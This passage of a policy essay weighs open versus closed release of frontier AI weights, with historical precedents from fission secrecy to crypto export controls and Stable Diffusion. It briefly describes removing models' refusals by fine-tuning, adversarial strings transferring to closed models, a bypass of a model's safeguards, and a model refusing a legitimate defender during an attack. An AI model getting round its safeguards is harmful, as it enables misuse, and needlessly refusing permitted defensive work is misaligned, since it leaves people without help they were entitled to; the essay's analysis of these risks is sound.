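The second assumption has the best evidence. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines more than 250 publications that needed a model's weights and more than 130 that used closed models, and divides their uses of models into eight types. Five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model to make it more efficient, combining models, and giving a model further general training. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internal workings, usually needed the weights because hosted services offered only limited versions.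 Only prompting, which means sending inputs to a model and studying its outputs, did not need the weights, and it was almost the only use researchers made of closed models.

CSET chose the 250 publications because they needed model weights, so the figures show which kinds of AI research would stop without weights, but not what share of all AI research would. One kind is research on the dangers of open release itself. Dombrowski and colleagues needed weights they could alter to measure how much dangerous skill Llama 3's refusals were blocking.

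According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), access to a model's weights is enough for evaluating and comparing models and for much of the research on how models reach their answers. But a researcher studying how the training data shaped a model's behaviour often also needs the data, or copies of the model saved during training.

The assumption about skill and computing power is weaker. Few universities can spare the dozens of expensive processors that the largest open models need. Seger and colleagues reported in 2023 that methods for studying models' internal workings were not yet practical on the largest models, though they may have improved since. Much of this research can use older or smaller models, except for work on abilities that appear only in the most capable ones. Research needs are therefore a good reason for somebody to keep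 publishing strong models, but a weaker reason for every company to publish its best.

### Equal means for defenders

Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar quality. Supporters of open release add that a hosted model may refuse to help in an emergency. Their favourite example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 attack on its systems. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that Anthropic's Fable 5 had failed to help because its safeguards could not detect that Hugging Face was defending itself (Formosa Deportiva, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*). His team then used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions (The Next Web, *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*).

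OpenAI had switched off the attacking agents' restrictions for an internal test. The law firm Mishcon de Reya observes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that the victim therefore had less access to capable tools than the attacker. It argues that a developer's safeguards mainly inconvenience people who follow the rules.

The incident shows that refusals can obstruct a legitimate defender, but Anthropic could have remedied this without publishing weights, by approving Hugging Face's security team in advance for a version with fewer refusals. Its Project Glasswing already gives selected organisations early access to its cybersecurity models. However, advance approval helps only organisations that already have it, and a company under attack may have no time to apply.

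### Freedom from being cut off

Customers can lose access to a hosted model through no fault of their own. The developer may retire it, raise the price or go bankrupt. A government may also intervene. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. About 100 cybersecurity leaders protested that this had taken the best models away from defenders.

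Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them. This argument requires only that losing the model would do serious harm and that the downloaded copy would stay usable. It usually does, although its owner still needs hardware and may get no further improvements. A government can also forbid businesses to use a model they already have, as some US officials were considering for Chinese models that July.

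The benefit and the danger both arise because the developer cannot stop people from using a model they have downloaded. A clinic can keep using the model against the developer's wishes, and so can a criminal gang. If someone screens users before granting access, the clinic again depends on someone else's permission.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Versions of all these arguments appear in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 25 companies and organisations signed on 24 July. Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3, and the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open models. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270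 signatories, and the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon but not Anthropic. Two days before the letter, more than 200 startups had separately warned the government that restrictions could create a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose a ban, arguing that closed models can also fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared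 data and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions. They do not discuss biological weapons, which are probably the hardest case for their position.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation. He also wants models tested before release.

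| Subject | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Organisations can build on advanced models without training their own | Agrees |
| Competition | Open weights create rivalry and lower costs | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Customers' control | Users keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees |
| Distillation | Targeted rules should deal with unlawful copying | Agrees, and wants action against industrial-scale operations |
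| Safeguards | More people can find flaws and develop protections | Doubts that open weights necessarily make this easier |
| Defence | Defenders need models comparable to those of attackers | Thinks broad access may well help attackers more |
| Government policy | No prohibition or premature restrictions | No ban, but mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models |

The signatories write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. They do not claim that broad access must help defenders more than attackers, though Amodei attributes that claim to them. Their argument still depends on something close to it, because equal access would be bad policy if attackers gained more from it than defenders.

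Mandatory testing can treat open and closed models differently, depending on what the testers count. A closed model with a dangerous skill might pass because filters and account checks keep most customers from using that skill. A realistic test of an open model with the same skill would have to assume that someone had removed its refusals. Tse and colleagues accept this difference and recommend more cautious capability limits for open models. The writer in AI Frontiers objects that rules designed around a developer's control over its model put open developers at a disadvantage, but would accept compulsory outside evaluation and a documented release decision if necessary.

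The two camps thus agree more about testing than about which results should stop a release. The AI Frontiers writer would allow release unless strong evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Amodei does not specify what result should stop a release. He also admits that testing would have to be global, including China, to work.

### Whether access favours attackers or defenders

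Amodei illustrates the dispute with a pandemic virus. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defenders with the same model might design a vaccine sooner, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate millions of people. Even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up the development and supply of COVID-19 vaccines, took a huge effort. Amodei expects defence against an engineered virus to take years at best, so giving both sides the same model would not give them the same chance of success.

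The effect of open release on expected harm depends on how much it changes the likelihood of an attack and how much it changes the damage from each attack. Suppose, for illustration, that it triples the yearly chance of an attack but helps defenders cut the damage by a third. Expected harm would then double, since 3 × 2/3 = 2. Defenders would have to cut the damage by two-thirds to keep expected harm from rising. A developer could also give the model only to vaccine researchers, which might achieve much of the reduction in damage without raising the chance of an attack as much.

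Software is more favourable to defenders. Seger and colleagues explain why using five factors from Shevlane and Dafoe: whether each side could obtain the information anyway, how well each can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether good solutions exist, and how easily those solutions spread. When someone publishes a flaw in ordinary software, attackers might well have found it themselves, and programmers can often fix it completely and distribute the fix automatically. Vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute.

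In this respect, flaws in AI models are more like biological vulnerabilities than flaws in ordinary software. Developers can often fix harmful behaviour only partly, and people with an open version may ignore the fix. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness helps attackers more with advanced AI than with ordinary software. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that defenders' advantage in software is not secure either.

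The biological danger remains uncertain. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological or similar weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it is far from showing that the model could give such help.

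Controlled trials would provide better evidence. Researchers could ask novices to do harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. One group would use an open model after hostile fine-tuning, another a hosted model with its safeguards on, and a third only the internet and textbooks. Amodei's example would be much weaker for that open model if the first group did no better than the others. If that group did much better, the signatories would need to show that defenders gained even more, for example by measuring how much faster vaccine laboratories worked with the same model.

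In cybersecurity, investigators could record how long known flaws stay open to attack before and after a major release, and how much damage attackers do in the meantime. Amodei wants developers to answer such questions by testing before release, but they cannot test how quickly hospitals will install updates or how many criminals will attempt attacks. Staged release could provide some of that evidence while the developer can still stop the rollout.

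### Commercial interests on both sides

Nvidia profits when more people run models, because most of them need its chips. According to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), frontier laboratories are designing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia, which makes users of open models more valuable to it as customers. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced plans in March 2026 to spend $26 billion over five years on developing open models.

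Other signatories have different reasons to want cheap, plentiful models. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder but also rents out computers on which customers can run open models, so it can earn money whether customers use OpenAI's models or open ones. Meta's free models make it harder for rivals to charge high subscription fees. Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back startups that can't afford to train a large model. Replit, which sells software tools built on other companies' models, would pay less for those models, and its president told Forlini he welcomed the price pressure.

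Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from models that only they control, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. If customers can download a model nearly as good, both companies will find it harder to charge high prices. Anthropic also accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, so it has a direct commercial grievance against some open developers.

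Guessing at motives from who signed is unreliable. 吕 said OpenAI was initially absent because it needed to protect its closed models, but OpenAI signed within days. Forlini then said OpenAI gave its support because it wanted to keep the government from deciding which models companies may offer. Both explanations are plausible, but if self-interest can explain either decision, it can't predict which one a company will make.

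Amodei's position is also hard to explain by self-interest alone. He opposes a ban on Chinese open models, even though it would protect Anthropic from competition. But the measures he supports on chips, distillation and testing could slow many of the same competitors. Companies' commercial interests are a good reason to demand independent checks of their private test results, but matter less when judging an argument whose premises anyone can examine, such as the one about vaccines.

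### What other kinds of access can provide

Seger and colleagues accept many of the aims of openness but think developers can often achieve them with less risk. Auditors can test a model through a hosted service, or download it under an agreement if they need the weights. Researchers can use an interface that allows more fine-tuning and inspection than ordinary customers get. Companies can pay members of the public to report dangerous behaviour, although the more than 1,500 submissions to OpenAI's trial with ChatGPT revealed little that its own testers had missed.

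Sharing the benefits of a model does not always require sharing the model. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery system that someone could also use to design poisons. A few people could operate it under strict controls while everyone who needed the medicines received them. Governments could spread AI profits through taxation, and citizens would gain more influence over AI companies from regulation or formal public consultation than from downloadable weights.

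These substitutes work less well when the developer has a reason to obstruct. A company that chooses its own auditors can choose friendly ones, and a researcher who needs its permission may avoid questions that would embarrass it. Seger and colleagues propose that an independent body decide who gets access, which would protect the company's critics. But researchers who want to examine a model's internal workings may still need near-complete access, and each copy outside the company adds to the risk of a leak.

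Closed release can achieve some of the aims of open release only in part. A developer could install a closed model on a hospital's own machines, which would keep patient records confidential but leave the hospital dependent on a contract. It could promise to keep old versions running so that scientists can repeat their experiments, but the scientists would have to trust the promise. Access that the developer can revoke cannot protect users from being cut off, or give people the freedom to study or alter a model without anyone's approval.

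Publishing a weaker model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, partly meets both. The AI Frontiers writer considers this inadequate because people who need the best performance would still depend on a few companies. How inadequate it is depends on the task. A school translating letters to parents might manage for years with a model that is six months behind, but such a model might not be enough for a security team facing attackers with the newest tools.

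### Permissible, better or owed

Supporters of openness may think that a developer is permitted to publish its model's weights, that publishing them would be better than the alternatives, or that the developer owes them to other people. Evidence for one of these claims is often too weak to support the next.

Developers may release a model openly if doing so breaches no duty to people whom its misuse might harm. If careful tests find little added danger, a developer can publish without proving that the benefits are large. The signatories are addressing governments and mainly defend this permission, so OpenAI and Google could sign while keeping their best models closed.

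An argument that open release is better has to compare it with other ways of achieving the same good. Hedlin (2026) makes such an argument in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. He writes that people around the world will use open models anyway, because they are often cheaper and let users adapt them and keep their data private. If careful developers refuse to publish, those people will use less safe models. A safer open model could reduce accidents among honest users, but it would do less about deliberate misuse. A criminal can pick the least restricted model available, just as many users of Stable Diffusion ignored the filtered version.

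A duty to publish a model requires more than showing that publication would do good. A novelist whose book would help many people does not usually owe them free copies, and a company that has paid to train a model can similarly claim that it does not owe anyone the weights. But a promise can create a duty. Moonshot named a date for publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and customers who planned around that date would have had a fair complaint if the company had withheld the weights without a good reason.

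A developer might also have a duty to release a model when others need it greatly and the developer would lose little by releasing it. Suppose a company stops selling a model that clinics and researchers rely on. It no longer earns anything from the model, so it would lose little by publishing the weights. If tests found the release safe, a refusal would be hard to justify. For a model still on sale, outsiders have a stronger claim to independent scrutiny than to the weights, because the company is asking them to accept its judgement about a risk they bear. The company could satisfy that claim by giving independently chosen auditors enough access to reach their own conclusions and letting them publish their findings.

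## Comparisons with other dangerous technologies

Both sides of the release debate argue from precedent. The companies behind the July 2026 letter compare open weights to open-source software, while others compare them to weapons. A writer in Palladium complained that a Chinese laboratory had published a model about as powerful as one that Washington was treating as "something just shy of a nuclear weapon".

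The argument for restricting release runs as follows.

1. Makers of dangerous things must control who obtains them.
2. Frontier models are dangerous in the relevant way.
3. Developers must therefore control who obtains frontier models.

Premise 1 is too broad, because companies sell kitchen knives and petrol to almost anyone. People expect strict control of only some dangerous things, so anyone making the argument has to show that models belong in that group. Whether they do depends mainly on five features.

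- **Severity of harm:** how bad the worst plausible misuse would be.
- **Ease of copying:** whether one release is enough to spread the thing everywhere.
- **Need for scarce materials:** whether someone who has the knowledge still lacks something that others can guard.
- **Speed of defence:** how quickly people can protect themselves.
- **Share of legitimate uses:** how many of the people affected by restrictions mean no harm.

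The case for controlling a technology is stronger when it can cause severe harm and defence against it is slow, and weaker when a large share of its uses are legitimate. Secrecy is less important if the technology requires scarce materials, because governments can guard those instead. If the technology is easy to copy, control before release matters more, since little control is possible afterwards.

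### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, they could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had feared such a weapon for years, tried to keep the research from Nazi Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his attempt from letters and interviews.

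Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's proposal for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, saying a cable might follow. Weeks passed without one, so Joliot's group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had just discovered the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and the *Physical Review* held back the Columbia papers. Leading British physicists promised their support, as did a group in Washington doing similar work.

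Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. His group also needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power. On 22 April the group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research.

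Szilard had more success in 1940, when Columbia withheld its finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and is therefore suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German physicists measured carbon's absorption wrongly that year and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they never obtained enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper in which Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. That summer Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged, without government involvement, for journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which kept the sensitive ones out of print.

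The episode supports withholding knowledge when the harm could be extreme and there is hardly any defence, but it also shows that withholding depends heavily on agreement among researchers. The 1939 plan failed because one group refused. The 1940 plan succeeded among American physicists who, as German troops overran France, had come to think of themselves as nearly at war. Secrecy can also alert others to the research, as it did when Soviet physicists noticed that prominent American names had vanished from the journals.

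Withholding the results delayed the spread of the knowledge, perhaps at a decisive moment, but could not prevent it for good. According to the CERN Courier, Szilard and his colleague James Franck were among the scientists who later warned policymakers that many countries could build bombs if they had the fissionable material. Governments have since put much of their effort into guarding that material. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced processor. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. But processors are much easier to obtain than enriched uranium, since anyone can rent them by the hour. Publishing weights also reveals more than Joliot's paper did, because a downloaded model is ready to run, while Joliot's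 readers still had to invent the bomb.

### Cryptography in the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that strong encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the source code, or even a paper explaining it. He sued in 1995. Under later rules, he could have exported the code without a licence in a printed book, but not on a floppy disk.

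In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein, holding that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publication because it gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no court review. They stressed that their ruling was narrow and that much software expresses nothing. The third judge dissented, arguing that most people use encryption code with no interest in reading it.

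The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion four months later so that a larger panel could hear the case. According to Bernstein's summary, the government added a big exception to its rules before the hearing could happen, and a lower court eventually dismissed the suit because the dispute was no longer ripe for decision. Peter Junger, a law professor who had brought a similar suit, explains in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that the leading decision treating programs as protected speech is therefore the Sixth Circuit's ruling in his own case.

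The export controls did damage long after the government relaxed them. Software companies had built a deliberately weak setting into their products to comply, and many products still had it in 2015. Researchers then discovered that attackers could force browsers to use it, a flaw they named FREAK. The researchers blamed the old American standards, according to Lever (2015). Censys' *The FREAK Attack* reports that 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable when the news broke.

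Cryptography is a good precedent for publishing. Almost everyone who uses encryption does so to protect themselves, and officials mainly feared losing access to intelligence, a serious but indirect harm. The case is a weaker guide to what a technology's developers owe the public, because the cryptographers wanted to publish and the state tried to stop them.

Weights also differ from Snuffle. The judges relied on the fact that programmers write source code for other people to read, and nobody can read the 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, points out that the best description of a model is the model itself, so AI scientists have traditionally shared models to let others check their results. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build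 free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

The US order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 was also an export control. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that the order followed a warning from Amazon about a way around Fable's safeguards. The order covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic found compliance so complicated that it withdrew both models from everyone. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open models. In the 1990s, American software companies similarly complained that export rules sent their customers to foreign competitors.

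### Disclosure of software vulnerabilities

A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells the company that makes it, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that this often helps defenders, because software fixes are usually quick, complete and easy to distribute.

Disclosing a flaw has a different effect when the repair is expensive. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the custom in computer security, where a repair can reach the public almost as quickly as news of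 the flaw.

For a model that is good at finding software flaws, this precedent supports giving defenders access before everyone else. Z.ai did roughly that with GLM-5.3, though only briefly. But someone who reports a flaw in a browser did not create it, and the browser's maker can fix it. A developer that publishes a model creates a new tool for finding flaws in everyone's products, and no single company can fix them all. A reasonable delay would therefore have to give many companies and their customers time to prepare.

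### Sellers of poisons and firearms

Sellers of dangerous goods often have to find out who is buying. In Victorian Britain, people bought arsenic as rat poison, and some used it to murder relatives. The Arsenic Act of 1851 made sellers record each sale and forbade them to sell to a stranger unless a witness known to both was present. They also had to colour small quantities with soot or indigo, so that nobody would mistake the powder for flour or sugar. The Act covered only arsenic, and Parliament did not control the sale of other poisons until 1868. The Arsenic Act's effect on murder is hard to isolate, because chemists had also become better at detecting arsenic in a body.

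The Brady Act of 1993 requires American gun dealers to run background checks on buyers. In a study published in 2000, Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook compared the 32 states that had to introduce checks with the remaining states, which already had similar laws. They found no significant difference in how homicide rates changed, but gun suicides among people aged 55 and over fell more in the states with new checks. One likely reason for the homicide result is that federal law did not require private sellers to run checks, so a criminal turned away by a dealer could buy from a private seller.

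These laws support checking customers who want the most dangerous capabilities while giving ordinary users access to the rest. They also suggest that checks achieve little when people can get the same capabilities without them, as they increasingly can from openly released models. When a closed model is still well ahead of open ones, its developer can do more than a gun dealer, because it can monitor how customers use the model and withdraw their access.

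The precedent fits open release less well because the developer often gives the weights away. Shevlane observes that regulation usually applies to the sale or use of a technology and seldom to scientists who create and share it. That explains why the law has treated selling and sharing differently, but it is a poor moral excuse, since a chemist who left arsenic out for anyone to take would have been at least as careless as one who sold it to strangers.

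### Open-source software

The companies that signed Nvidia's letter trace open weights back to 1980s programmers who rejected the belief that software advances only under tight company control. They argue that the success of open-source software shows transparency can be safer than obscurity, and that the same may be true of AI.

Their security argument assumes that when more people can inspect a product, they find and repair its faults. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whom Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, argues that this works for software because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and publishing them prompts programmers to improve the code. But open inspection doesn't guarantee that faults are found. One of the bugs behind FREAK was in OpenSSL, whose open-source code anyone could have checked.

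Model weights are harder to inspect and repair than source code. A programmer can read code and find the faulty line, but Seger and colleagues explain that failures in advanced models are hard to trace because researchers poorly understand how the models work. Users also have less reason to install a fix. A software update normally protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes something the user could do before. Someone who uses an image generator to make nude art, for example, has a reason to keep the old version.

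Opening one model can also reveal weaknesses in others. Seger and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. This partly supports openness, since outsiders discovered a problem that closed developers needed to know about. But while those developers could change their own services, nobody could update every copy of Llama 2.

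The comparison with free software is much stronger for cost and competition. Businesses can build on a free model as they do on free software, even if no one understands the model's weights. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, which opposes restrictions on open models, holds that neither open nor closed technology is inherently better and that the right choice depends on the use. This view is more cautious than the claim that openness makes AI safer, and the history of software supports it better.

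### How the precedents compare

The following scores are rough judgements, based on each technology's typical dangers.

| Technology | Severity of harm | Ease of copying | Need for scarce materials | Speed of defence | Share of legitimate uses | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results | Extreme | High once printed | High | Very slow | Mixed: power and weapons | Withhold by common agreement |
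| Encryption | Moderate and indirect | High | Low | Slow for spies who want to read messages | Very high | Publish |
| Details of a software flaw | Low to high | High | Low | Usually days to weeks | High, mainly for repair | Delay, then publish |
| Poisons and firearms | High, but usually local | Low | Moderate: the buyer needs the item itself | Slow | High | Sell after checking the buyer |
| Open-source software | Usually low | High | Low | Usually days to weeks | Very high | Publish |

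Like encryption and open-source software, frontier model weights are easy to copy, and a large share of their uses are legitimate. Using them requires more hardware than using ordinary software, but nothing as rare as enriched uranium. How severely a model could harm people and how quickly they could defend against it both depend on what someone uses it to do, so neither can be scored for the model as a whole.

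### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe propose five factors for weighing how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. With these factors, one can judge a new case without choosing a single precedent. Seger and colleagues used them to compare software flaws with biological ones.

Published research most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply it but could not have produced it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in the "Goldilocks zone". A state laboratory might make the discovery on its own, and a beginner might not understand the paper. Who falls in the zone depends on what is published. A new scientific idea helps experts, working code helps people with less skill, and model weights help those who could not afford to train the model.

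Publishing information about a dangerous technology helps defenders if it alerts them to a danger they did not know about. The technical details may also help them defend against it, but this depends on the technology. For example, the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but does not help it build a better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the possibility that another group may be about to publish the same work, a consideration central to marginal risk. They think a researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to adopt. By that standard, OpenAI could not have justified releasing gpt-oss by pointing to existing Chinese models. The standard makes sense for a profession agreeing on common rules, as the physicists did in 1940, but it is less convincing for a company whose rivals will publish regardless of what it does.

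Shevlane and Dafoe's paper followed a 2019 dispute over text-generating models, in which many researchers borrowed arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University, for instance, built their own version of GPT-2 and criticised OpenAI for withholding its model for several months, when researchers often delay publishing a software flaw for only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe object that misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social life, which a software update cannot fix. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise each other by voice.

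A company could try to detect fake voices automatically, but it might have to monitor its calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also test their fakes against a public detector until some get through. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security.

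They count only the effects on misuse, so a release that helps attackers somewhat could still be worthwhile for its benefits to medicine or education. They also wrote before models could carry out serious cyberattacks. When a model attacks software, defenders can respond with repairs and automatic updates, so the lessons of computer security apply again, though GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest that defenders have less time than people assumed when drawing those lessons. For impersonation and biology, the warning against copying the practices of software security still seems right.

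### One model, several precedents

A frontier model may be able to write encryption software, find flaws in a browser, imitate a colleague and answer questions about viruses. The closest precedent is different for each ability.

| Capability | Closest precedent | Reason | Release it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing encryption software | Cryptography | Nearly all users want protection | Open |
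| Finding software flaws | Vulnerability disclosure | Repairs exist but take time | Defenders first, then open |
| Imitating a real person | Master-key locks | The weakness is useful and costly to remove | Closed, with monitoring |
| Helping to make a pathogen | Fission research | Extreme harm and slow defence | Closed, with access for approved researchers |

Pathogens are the clearest example of why cryptography cannot be the model for every technology. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing how to make a virus of that kind would do little to help defenders. Biologists have also argued over publishing dangerous research, most famously experiments with H5N1 influenza. In one respect a pathogen is a worse problem than a nuclear bomb, because making it may not require any material as rare and easy to guard as enriched uranium.

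A developer that hosts its model can set different access rules for different capabilities. It can let everyone write encryption software, give security teams more freedom to look for flaws, and answer detailed questions about viruses only for approved laboratories. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets all its capabilities together, so the developer has to make one decision for all of them.

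When a developer decides whether to publish a model, a rarely used capability can outweigh the rest. Suppose publishing a model would bring $400 million a year in benefits, mostly from programming, but would also raise the yearly chance of a $1 trillion epidemic by one in a thousand. The expected loss would be $1 billion a year, even if hardly anyone asked the model about biology. If the developer could remove the dangerous knowledge and keep three-quarters of the benefits, publishing the altered model would gain $300 million a year. Methods for removing knowledge from weights therefore matter a great deal, though so far they work better for biology than for cyberattacks.

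Transformer published a proposal to judge open releases by their level of capability, with help from specialists. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already has scientists who assess how new technology affects the chemical weapons treaties, and NATO has a cyber defence centre. Such bodies could tell a developer how dangerous a model is in their fields. The developer would still have to weigh a good report on one capability against a bad report on another before release, because the same file contains both capabilities.

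## Whether publicly funded research carries a duty to restrict release

Much of the research behind generative models comes from universities and public laboratories, and some public institutions also train and publish models. A publicly funded scientist might accept that companies have a special responsibility for release but deny that she has one. She could argue that taxpayers paid for her work, that scientists normally publish their findings, and that the government can step in if it considers a result too dangerous.

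Nobody seems to have defended this argument as a whole in print. The following reconstruction combines positions that different people have taken separately.

1. The public paid for the research, so the results belong to the public.
2. Open publication is the norm of science.
3. Only the state may impose restrictions on publication.
4. Researchers therefore need not restrict what they publish or what others later release.

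The Free Software Foundation Europe's slogan "Public Money? Public Code!" expresses a version of premise 1 for software that governments pay for. The sociologist Robert Merton defended something like premise 2 in 1942, when he wrote that discoveries belong to the whole community and that secrecy is contrary to the values of science. A US government directive of 1985 supports premise 3. The physicist Percy Bridgman came close to the conclusion in 1947.

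The conclusion can mean that researchers have a duty to share their results, that they have no duty to restrict them, or that they bear no responsibility for what a company later builds on them. People can accept one and reject the others. A mathematician may think she owes nobody her unpublished notes and also deny responsibility for a weapons company's use of her theorem. A virologist may feel bound to share her findings but leave the most dangerous details out of the published version.

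Public funding supports a duty to share research less strongly than it seems to. Since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities have been able to patent inventions they make with federal money and license them to companies. Public ownership does not entitle everyone to a copy either. The American and Russian governments keep stocks of smallpox virus, and members of the public cannot obtain samples. Paying for research gives the public a reason to expect that the research will serve it, but the public includes the people whom a dangerous release would harm, so the same reason can favour restraint.

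### What the public paid for in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a good test of the argument because a university group invented the method with public money, and a company paid to turn it into a model that millions of people used.

Björn Ommer, a computer scientist who moved from Heidelberg University to LMU Munich in 2021, led the group. That December, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) described a way to build diffusion models with less computing power. A diffusion model learns to make pictures by removing noise added to its training images. Earlier versions worked on every pixel, whereas the Munich group's models worked on a compressed version of each image. In a test of filling in missing parts of pictures, this was at least 2.7 times as fast as working on pixels and gave better results. Germany's economics ministry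 supported the research through a project on safe AI for self-driving cars. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the main public funder of university science in the country, also supported it.

Rombach and colleagues also warned that cheaper image generation would widen access to the technology but make it easier to create and spread manipulated pictures. They named deepfakes as a common problem that disproportionately harmed women. They wrote this eight months before the public release of Stable Diffusion, so the general kind of misuse that followed was foreseeable.

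Stability AI became involved only after the group had published the research, according to PetaPixel's *Stability AI, Makers of Stable Diffusion, Could Be in Huge Trouble* (2024). Ommer told Forbes that, as far as he knew, the company had not heard of the work while his group was doing it, and he complained that Stability AI had used its press department to rewrite history. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, replied that the company had repeatedly described itself as a collaborator alongside LMU and the start-up Runway. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) reports both men's statements.

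The company mainly contributed computing power. LMU's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) confirms that the model was trained on Stability AI's servers, and Ommer credited the additional computing power and training examples with making it one of the most powerful of its kind. Mostaque put the market price of the computing at about $600,000. Before the release, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*.

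After that, the university's role is hard to separate from the company's. The announcement credits Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach, a doctoral researcher at LMU, with leading the work. Their names, not Stability AI's, head the copyright notice in the model's licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), from Ommer's group, CompVis. Rombach and two of his co-authors later worked for Stability AI and had left by March 2024.

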